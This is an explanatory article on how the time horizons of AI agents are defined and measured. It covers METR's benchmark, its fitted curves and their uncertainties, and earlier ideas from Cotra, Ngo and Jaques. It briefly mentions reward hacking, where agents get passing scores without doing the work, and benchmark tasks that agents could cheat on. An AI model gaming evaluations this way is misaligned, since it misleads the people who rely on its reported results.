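# Time Horizons of Language-Model Agents: From Minutes of Work to Multi-Year Roles

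## What an agent's time horizon means

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools and responding to their output. Its time horizon is, loosely, the length of the longest task it can complete without losing track of the work or making a mistake it cannot recover from. An agent that can fix a small bug may be unable to run a month-long project. One that can run the project may still be unable to hold a job for years, because a job's goals change and much of the knowledge it requires can be learned only by doing the job.

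Researchers use "time horizon" for several different measures, which are easy to confuse. The best-known comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the task-completion time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model is expected to complete half of the tasks that take skilled humans two hours, not that the agent can work for two hours.

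### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token at a time. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, store what it learned in training and normally stay fixed after release. Everything else that should influence the answer, such as the user's request or the contents of a file, has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

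A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), treats some of that text as commands. The model writes a tool call, which is a short instruction in an agreed format, such as one to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the instruction and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes its next call. This loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens. The harness may also store notes, retry failed commands or start other agents.

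A time horizon describes a model and its harness together, even when people quote it for the model alone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports as a recurring finding that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can finish, and that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, likewise expects significant gains from fairly simple improvements to the harness.

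Developers also train models to act, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward based on how each attempt went, and has its weights adjusted to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) formalises this process. An agent receives an instruction *u*, takes an action *a* (such as a tool call), gets back an observation *o* (the tool's response), and repeats. A complete attempt, or episode, is the sequence τ = (*u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*_L, *o*_L), where *L* is the number of turns. The reward comes only at the end and is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent's policy, π_θ, is the rule by which it picks actions, where θ stands for the weights. The notation doesn't specify how long a turn lasts, so a turn could take a second or a whole night.

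### Five quantities that people confuse

| Quantity | What it measures | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | How long a skilled person needs for the task | Hours of work |
| Running time | How long the agent spends on it by the clock | Minutes or hours |
| Number of steps | How many actions the agent takes in sequence | Tool calls or turns |
| Length of context | How much text the model has in view as it works | Tokens |
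| Persistence | How long information or learning stays available | Sessions, weeks, years |

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a main author on the original study describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and complains that readers keep taking it for the time an AI can work alone. An agent may take much less or much more time than a person would on the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions: they look up less, and they often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial. As an example of a slower agent, AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* points to Anthropic's model Claude, which spent hours in the video game Pokémon wandering through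 levels that a person could finish in minutes. A long running time is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can do, since an agent stuck in a loop can also run all night.

The time a task takes a human depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing faults in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background in the work.

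The time a task takes a human does not translate evenly into difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Increasing an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

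The number of steps an agent takes depends partly on its tools. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes agents that worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Giving them higher-level actions that combined several smaller ones cut the number of steps without changing the puzzles or how long a person would need to solve them. The number of steps also doesn't show how much time has passed. An agent that starts a twelve-hour simulation and then reads the result takes only two steps in twelve hours.

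Context length also varies independently of the number of steps. Chen and colleagues point out that a task with many steps can fit through a short context if the harness keeps summarising or discarding the older record, though this risks losing a detail that matters later. Conversely, a question about one clause in a thousand-page contract can fill the context window and take a single step.

Persistence is different from a large context window, though people often confuse the two. A system with an enormous window can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. A system can also have lasting memory without ever facing a long task, as when an assistant stores a user's preferences between short, unrelated chats. Memory here can mean either notes in a file or changes to the model's weights. The agent must find and read notes before it can use them, whereas a change to the weights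 alters what the model can do without notes, much as practice changes a person.

### What counts as one long task

A series of short, independent tasks does not count as one long task. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. A thousand people could each solve one problem within an hour, without needing to know what the others had found. A search for a few hidden facts in ten million words of text can be divided up in the same way.

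METR reserves the word "task" for a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Its main example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Extra workers are little help because they can't see the next problem until someone fixes the current one, and they would need to know that history too.

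Work is long in this sense to the degree that its later parts depend on earlier ones. Fifty letters to customers are fifty short tasks, unless the answer to the third letter changes what the firm can promise in the fortieth. Much office work can be divided into pieces like this, but a few connections between the pieces cause most of the trouble.

### Two earlier definitions

The phrase "horizon length" entered forecasting through *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report tried to estimate when the computing power to train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, would become affordable. Cotra defines "effective horizon length" as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has made it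 better or worse. It is measured in "subjective seconds", the passage of time from the model's perspective.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described the horizon more simply as how long the model does things in series before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. For a model that predicts text, that may be one word. For a model that plays the strategy game StarCraft, it may be a ten-minute match, and for evolution, it is the years an animal lives before it does or does not reproduce. Cotra distinguished this from noise in the feedback. If developers reveal the right answer for only half the images in a training set, they can compensate by processing more images in parallel. If the task is to walk to the kitchen and make coffee, the feedback may be clear, but it still comes only at the end of each attempt. Rewarding correct steps along the way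 can shorten the wait.

Cotra's horizon is a property of a training problem, whereas METR's is a property of a finished agent. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks to label handwritten digits one at a time. They lengthened the horizon *h* from 1 step to 256 purely by changing how heavily the training algorithm discounted later rewards (the discount rate was γ = 1 − 2/(*h* + 1)), while the time a person needs to recognise a digit stayed the same. A longer horizon in Cotra's sense means that training takes more compute, while a longer horizon in METR's sense means that the agent is more capable.

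*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) is a closer precursor to today's measure. In it, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested treating artificial general intelligence as a matter of degree. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. The time limit applies only to the human experts, and Ngo deliberately left aside how much computing power the AI uses.

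*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human task times, presents METR's time horizon as a measurable version of Ngo's idea, and Kwa and colleagues also credit Ngo. But Ngo set a much higher bar, because a one-hour AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking that can be done in an hour. A one-hour horizon on METR's measure requires only a 50% chance of meeting a set standard on one-hour tasks, drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model could comfortably reach that horizon without being a one-hour AGI.

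A reader's comment on Ngo's post raises an objection that applies to every definition based on human time. Summarising a 10,000-page book and researching a new kind of lidar (a laser distance sensor) can both take a person a month. The commenter, who had done such lidar work, thought AI would soon be able to summarise the book, but that language models would not be able to do the research without new algorithms. During that month the engineer builds a web of concepts that nobody has written down, and can then answer new questions about the device almost instantly. In the commenter's view, a model can use knowledge stored in its weights in ways that it cannot use information in its context window.

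Ngo replied that the framework already covers this case because a month of lidar research counts as a one-month task. He also thought the book was harder than it looked, because an expert given a month would work out how its ideas connect. But he accepted that his framework implies AI will become able to do different one-month tasks at more similar times than one would otherwise expect. His reply preserves the definition but doesn't refute the commenter's main point that two tasks can take a person equally long and require very different amounts of learning along the way. METR's tasks are self-contained and require no prior knowledge of the project, so they mostly test work that needs less learning.

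### The effective time horizon

For projects and jobs, the more useful quantity is the effective time horizon, which is the longest period of connected work over which an agent acts, learns and adapts coherently enough to succeed. The thousand maths problems don't count as connected work because they are separate tasks. Following Chen and colleagues, an agent acts coherently if it keeps its actions consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without drifting unnoticed or forgetting commitments. Learning means that what the agent finds out in the second week improves its work in the tenth. Adapting means revising the plan when a supplier fails or the client wants something else, rather than treating the old plan as the goal.

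This period includes waiting, when an agent's speed is less of an advantage. An agent may read job applications quickly but still need six months to find out whether it made a good hire. Events outside the agent determine this feedback delay, the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right.

A claim about an agent's time horizon must also specify how much supervision the agent gets. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. METR's measurements cannot answer this because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human. An agent might keep a project on course for a month with weekly corrections but for only two days without them. Both figures would be effective time horizons, for different levels of supervision.

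## How long different kinds of work require an agent to stay coherent

The effective time horizon an agent needs depends on the job. The best-known attempt to measure the time horizons of jobs dates from the 1950s, when the psychologist Elliott Jaques was a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts whose staff kept quarrelling over differences in pay. Jaques proposed grading every job by one number, its "time-span of discretion", which is roughly the length of the longest task an employee works on before the manager can tell whether the employee has used good judgement.

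### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Discretion here means the part of a task that instructions can't cover. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969) gives the example of a foreman who sends a new worker to buy a wrench. The foreman can specify the size, the price and even the shop, and can easily check whether the worker followed the instructions. If the foreman can't describe the right wrench well enough, he has to send someone with the experience to choose one. Poor choices are harder to detect than failures to follow instructions, because managers often notice poor choices only after their effects have built up.

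For example, a manager expects an invoice clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day. If the clerk checks only 28 or 29, the backlog after two weeks is just 10 or 20 invoices, and the manager needs another week or two to be sure that something is wrong. The job's time-span is therefore about four weeks, although no invoice takes much more than an hour. Jaques later simplified the method by measuring the time from the day the manager assigns a task to the day it is due, rather than the delay before the manager can be sure of a problem.

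When a job includes several tasks at once, the longest one determines how long the agent must stay coherent. An employee can always take time from a two-year project to finish this week's report, and nobody can tell whether that was wise until the project is due.

Jaques concluded that organisations fall into natural layers, with boundaries at particular time-spans. Gould describes these layers in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries* as follows:

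| Time-span | Typical position | What the work requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day to 3 months | Shop or office floor | Producing a set result, with a choice of method |
| 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager or professional | Judging what each case needs |
| 1 to 2 years | Head of a department | Designing procedures for a continuing series of cases |
| 2 to 5 years | General manager | Finding gaps in what the organisation does and developing something new |
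| 5 to 10 years | Head of a subsidiary company | Rethinking the field the organisation works in |
| 10 to 20 years | Head of a group of subsidiaries | Dealing with whole social systems, often worldwide |
| 20 to 50 years | Head of a very large corporation | The same, over a longer period |

Most of the evidence for this scheme concerns pay. Gould measured the time-spans of posts in four academic libraries and asked the staff what pay they would consider fair. The time-spans ran from two weeks to 18 months and correlated with this "felt-fair" pay at +0.95. Richardson, in *Fair Pay and Work*, reported a direct relationship between time-span and felt-fair pay at the American company Honeywell. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, found that Jaques's measure of work also predicted the actual pay of 152 public employees.

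These results show that people think jobs with longer tasks deserve higher pay. Senior employees also control more staff and more money, so the results don't show that longer tasks make a job harder. Gould couldn't measure 4 of the 37 library posts, and attributed such failures to unclear lines of authority.

Laner and colleagues tried the method at industrial plants around San Francisco and found it less reliable for wage earners than for managers. Different analysts got different results for the same job, and workers in jobs with the same time-span disagreed more about fair pay. Even under good conditions, the precision was only about ±20%. The method also relies on a single longest task, which makes the result fragile. Jaques had found that a plant manager might have tasks of two, three and five years, all involving new equipment or plant extensions, while running the plant from day to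 day involved nothing longer than 18 months. An interviewer who missed these occasional projects would therefore underestimate the manager's time-span by 70%.

At the top of organisations, real tasks are shorter than the theory predicts. *Models and Theories of Executive Leadership* (Zaccaro, 1996), a review of the evidence written for the US Army, covers interviews with eight four-star generals. The theory predicts time-spans of 20 years or more for them, but their usual tasks lasted 5 to 9 years, though they could picture events about 19 years ahead. Zaccaro found limited support for seven separate levels, and none of the military studies tested whether looking further ahead made an organisation perform better. Some researchers Zaccaro cites think it can make performance worse, because a detailed long-term plan is hard to change when conditions change.

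Jaques also claimed that people differ in how long a task they can handle. *Time Span of Discretion* (Saffo, 2011) describes this as each person's natural time horizon. The magazine strategy+business compared the idea to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that breeds people for different ranks. We can measure what a job demands without accepting this claim about people, and that measurement is the useful part for thinking about agents.

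### What four kinds of work demand

The first column of figures below draws on Jaques's levels. The other entries are rough estimates, and individual jobs vary a great deal.

| Kind of work | Longest connected piece | Feedback delay | What the agent must remember | What it must learn that no manual contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | Hours to 3 months | Minutes to about a month | Instructions, the state of each case, agreed exceptions | Which cases are unusual and whom to ask about them |
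| Managerial tasks | 3 months to 2 years | Weeks for output, 6 to 12 months for a new hire | Promises, who is doing what, earlier feedback to staff | What each person can handle and which complaints signal a real problem |
| Project planning | Months to 5 years | Until each milestone, or the end of the project | Why the team made each decision, what depends on it, which options failed | Whose estimates are reliable and what the client will accept |
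| Long-run institutional roles | 5 to 25 years or more | Years to decades | Commitments, precedents, the reasons behind rules | Whose support matters and when the institution's aims should change |

Office tasks are the easiest to describe in advance, but feedback on them can still be slow. An invoice clerk may finish dozens of tasks a day, yet slightly poor work can go unnoticed for a month. An agent doing the same job could repeat a small mistake thousands of times before anyone caught it.

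Much managerial work has no clear beginning or end. Laner and colleagues mention the service manager of a car dealership, whose tasks start whenever a customer brings in a car. Each repair is short, but the manager has promised every customer a completion date, and a promise to one limits what the manager can offer the next. To do this well, the manager has to know which mechanic is good at which job, and that knowledge goes out of date as staff change.

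Feedback on a plan can take months to arrive because a bad estimate for the ninth month does no harm until then. Good planners deal with this partly by leaving distant plans vague. Zaccaro describes interviews with 15 corporate general managers whose agendas extended up to 20 years ahead but whose detailed plans covered only the nearer future. An agent that planned this way would need to remember both the plan and the reasons for it, so that it could tell which parts to keep when circumstances changed.

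Institutional roles can involve decisions whose results appear after the person who made them has left. *A Different Interpretation of Elliott Jacques' Levels of Work* (Jacobs, 2006) gives the example of the US Air Force's B-52 bombers, most of which are older than their pilots and could fly for another 40 or 50 years. Anyone deciding whether to keep them has to consider what else the money could buy over that period. Jaques and Bygrave (2001) proposed that large corporations make 25-year plans with milestones at 1, 3, 7 and 12 years. The milestones can show early on whether the plan is on course, but not whether the 25-year goal was worth pursuing. If an AI held such a role, its developer might also replace the model several times during that time.

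### Ngo's ladder from one second to one year

Richard Ngo's definition of a "t-AGI", a system that beats most experts given time *t* on most cognitive tasks, comes with a list of what each length of time allows a person to do. The examples in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* include:

| Time given to the human expert | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object, or judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
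| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, or looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | Diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion, or writing a short article |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, or learning to use new software well |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, or becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo places most white-collar tasks at one hour. Longer tasks also differ in kind. A doctor can diagnose many patients using knowledge from medical school, but someone who spends a month entering a new field has to learn that field during the task.

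Ngo's ladder ends at about the point where Jaques's department heads begin, partly because the two scales measure different things. Ngo, like METR, counts the time a person spends working on a task, while Jaques counts calendar time, including weeks when the employee waits or works on something else. A job with a two-year time-span might therefore consist mostly of one-hour and one-day tasks on Ngo's ladder.

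Ngo also stops at one year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require a full understanding of the whole. His example is the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which took far longer than a year. One reader objected that learning higher mathematics or becoming a surgeon takes more than a year. The reader also argued that AI could master every current profession and still leave work for people if it couldn't learn new ones as they arose.

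### An illustrative example: a year of company accounts

A company with 20 employees might ask an agent in November to move its accounts to new software, start using it on 1 January and keep the books for that year. The job would end the following January, when an outside accountant approves the annual accounts. It would last about 14 months by the calendar, which puts it in the same layer as a department head's job on Jaques's scale, but an experienced bookkeeper might need only 100 working days in total.

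Most of those days consist of tasks that take hours. The agent exports the list of customers, imports unpaid invoices and matches each week's bank payments to the right bills. Many of these tasks can be checked quickly by comparing the totals in the two systems. An agent that could work reliably for one day at a time could do nearly all of them.

Other parts of the work depend on decisions made months earlier. In November, the agent chooses the headings for the company's spending and puts repairs and new equipment together. In July, a bank considering a loan asks how much the company has spent on new equipment. With separate headings, the agent could have answered in a minute, but now it has to spend days going back through six months of entries. In March, the owner lets a struggling customer pay in instalments, so sending that customer a standard reminder letter in August would break a promise.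 The agent also discovers that one supplier bills under two names, which makes duplicate bills look like separate purchases. This isn't in any manual, and the discovery is useful only if the agent still applies it in the autumn.

Some results appear only at year end. Suppose the old system shows £40,000 of stock when the agent copies the figure in January, because nobody has entered the December count, which found £31,000. The agent checks that the two systems agree, and they do. During the year the company buys £200,000 of goods, and the next December count finds £35,000 left. The cost of the goods sold is the opening stock plus purchases minus the closing stock:

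- As recorded: £40,000 + £200,000 − £35,000 = £205,000.
- Correct figure: £31,000 + £200,000 − £35,000 = £196,000.

The reported profit is therefore £9,000 too low. The copying took seconds, but its effect appears a year and thousands of entries later, when theft or higher purchase prices could explain the gap equally well. To find the cause, the agent needs a record of where the opening figure came from and a reason to doubt it.

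### Does long work divide into short tasks?

Most of the accounts example looks like a chain of short tasks that one worker could hand to another with good notes. If all long work is like this, an agent doesn't need a very long time horizon to do it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, makes a version of this argument for software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra observes that human work seems to become easier to divide as it gets longer. Fixing one failing test might take an hour, and several people couldn't usefully split that hour because every step depends on the one before. A simple browser game takes about a day to build, and its parts still affect each other constantly. But on a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory page. Teams almost always divide projects that take years of labour.

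Cotra therefore suspects that most large software projects look like one long task but are really many tasks that take a few weeks each. In an extreme version of this view, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would spend their 80 hours dividing up the work and others would do the pieces. With written records, no agent would need to understand the whole project.

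Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into separate tasks would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the bigger picture, which their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months. But Cotra expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people do. Agents have already built some very large, well-specified programs by dividing the work.

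The opposing view is that some parts of long work, such as choosing the tasks, can't be split off. Delegation shortens the time-span of the people who receive the pieces, but the manager still has to coordinate the pieces until all are finished. The commenter who raised the lidar example against Ngo also argued that people who do science or start businesses choose for themselves which areas to explore. A list of well-chosen tasks already reflects that choice.

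A second difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. The managers Laner and colleagues interviewed struggled even to list the tasks they gave their staff. They offered descriptions such as "to take care of maintenance" and found it hard to say how much work was enough. Yet when a customer complained or another department fell behind, they could quickly tell whose judgement had slipped.

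This evidence also partly supports the other side, because patient questioning brought out the managers' standards. When a manager couldn't say how many invoices a clerk should check, the interviewer asked whether one a day was slow, whether a thousand was possible, and so on until the range narrowed to 30 to 35. Agents could ask many such questions. It is less clear that questions could extract what the lidar engineer learned, since that knowledge also applies to design changes nobody had thought of when the notes were written.

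Late feedback is the hardest part of long work to remove by dividing the work among agents. In the accounts example, the opening stock figure passed its check, so an agent responsible only for moving the data would have reported success. Adding more agents wouldn't make the year end come sooner. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which leaves out work that people can do in parallel. Running the accounts for a year would still count as a year-long task under this measure.

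The two views make different predictions. If long work can be divided into short tasks, agents that are reliable on tasks of a few weeks should soon manage projects lasting years, mostly by keeping better records. A new agent that takes over halfway through with full notes should do about as well as one that has been there from the start. If important parts of the work can't be divided, performance should keep falling as projects get longer, even when the agent can do every piece. Failures should come mainly from choosing the wrong pieces or from pieces that don't fit together, and the new agent should do worse than the original one, however good the notes are.

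The case for dividing work into pieces is strongest for well-specified software, where a team can test each piece soon after finishing it. The case is weaker for most jobs because, as METR points out, they usually involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR gives this as one reason why agents with an eight-hour time horizon couldn't automate all jobs.

The dispute matters more for current agents than for human employees, because a person who stays on a project keeps what they have learned, whether or not they write it down. A model whose weights stay fixed keeps only what is in its context window or its notes. Once the work outgrows the context window, the agent that started the project is in much the same position as a new agent reading its notes, so it can't keep any knowledge that it couldn't pass on in writing.

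## How task length is measured and what models now reach

Whether long work divides into short tasks depends partly on how long a "short" task can be, and for agents that length is growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour. METR gets these figures by giving the same tasks to people and agents and measuring how the agents' success rate changes with the time the people needed.

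### Timing people and running agents

METR starts by collecting self-contained tasks whose results a program can score. The original set had to span a very wide range of difficulty to cover models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of 2025. The easiest tasks were 66 single steps from a software developer's work, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The hardest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

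METR then pays skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the task's length. This reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took when checking the task for faults.

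These people are newcomers to each task, like the new hires in METR's comparison. METR accepts this because a task that depended on an office's private history would be unfair to both the contractor and the agent. But timing newcomers makes the horizons look longer than timing regular staff would. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that gap also applied to longer tasks, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

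For each new model, METR first tests harnesses on a small separate set of tasks and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then makes six independent attempts at every task in the main set, within limits on time and tokens. METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work as intended. Software and people flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

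### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for each task. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. In the form that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses, the curve has two unknowns:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β · log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is 50%. Each doubling of *t* lowers the left-hand side by β.

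Suppose an agent succeeds in 48 of 60 attempts at 15-minute tasks and 12 of 60 attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, and over that range the logarithm of the odds falls from +1.39 to −1.39, so the slope β is 2.77 / 4 = 0.69 per doubling. The odds reach 1 to 1 two doublings above 15 minutes, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The curve also gives estimated success rates for untested lengths, such as 67% on a half-hour task and 33% on a two-hour task.

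No curve can match the results of hundreds of tasks exactly, so METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. In the original study, β averaged about 0.6. At that slope, success falls from 80% to 50% over 2.3 doublings of task length, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% one. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a similar slope. METR first gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two horizons imply a β of about 0.56, with a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

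A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, some of which an agent may always complete and others always fail. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent, so someone who knows which kinds of task an agent fails can predict its results much better than they could from the curve.

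Gaps in the data can also distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study. The model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the fitted curve below its actual results on shorter tasks.

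### What METR has found since 2025

| Published | Tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 14 | About 1 hour | 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | 31 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.3 months since 2023 |
| November 2026 | New, longer tasks added | More than before | 27 hours | 3.6 months |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first published by Kwa and colleagues in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024.

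METR's second version, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy for an agent to cheat on. METR reported that the changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% to 3 hours 34 minutes and lowered that of one version of the older GPT-4 by 57% to 3.6 minutes. Because old models scored lower and new ones higher, the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 131 days with the new tasks, compared with every 165 days with the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, because METR had kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

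METR soon needed harder tasks again. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential growth on tasks that software can check and weaker performance on work that calls for judgement. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

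A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold for seven months. As a rough check on the faster figure, going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build their own software, puts the doubling time at 129 days, also about 4.2 months, using METR's data since 2023. The estimate depends on the starting date and the choice of models, but all three are much shorter than the original seven months.

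### How uncertain the figures are

To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. If the agent completes almost everything in the set, there is little data at the long end of the curve, and small changes in the results on those tasks can move the 50% point by many hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. That 13-fold difference equals more than a year of progress at the current pace.

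Adding long tasks helps only if METR knows how long they take people. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 and used estimates for the rest. Timing people is expensive, and many who start a very long task don't finish it.

Errors in the human times bias the horizons as well as adding noise. Some tasks are in the "long" group partly because someone overestimated their length, so an agent that completes them seems able to do longer work than it can. In METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry estimates that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The same errors make the curve too flat, so the 80% horizons may be about 20% too low.

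Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. People who gave up would probably have taken longer than those who finished, so METR's average makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

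The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error affects the trend only if its relative size changes with task length. ErnestScribbler points to one possible error of this kind. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Outsiders can't test for this without more data from METR.

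Models' scores on broad collections of other tests tend to rise with their time horizons, so they provide a rough check on the 27-hour figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the writer Benjamin Todd used an index of this kind, compiled by Anthropic, to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. This check isn't fully independent, because it uses METR's earlier data to convert scores into hours. Naam criticises the estimate, arguing that agents' horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter.

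### Horizons in other fields

A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't apply to other kinds of work. METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the same model might have a horizon of days in one kind of work and minutes in another.

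Comparisons between fields are also less precise. Most published tests give only a model's overall score, not its results on each task, and that score isn't enough to determine both *h* and β. For these tests, METR assumes that β is 0.6, as in its original tasks, and calculates *h* from the score. METR leaves out tests on which most models have a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. A time horizon would mean little for these tests because the time a person needs hardly predicts whether the agent will succeed.

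Even within AI research, success rates depend heavily on where the tasks come from. At a β of 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 87% of three-hour tasks. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks.

### Objections to the benchmark

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His main complaint is that the tasks are contrived, and he takes most of his evidence for this from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. No task involves working with or competing against others. Few require the agent to use a limited resource carefully, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. An agent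 could therefore do well on METR's tasks and still damage a company's accounts with one careless payment.

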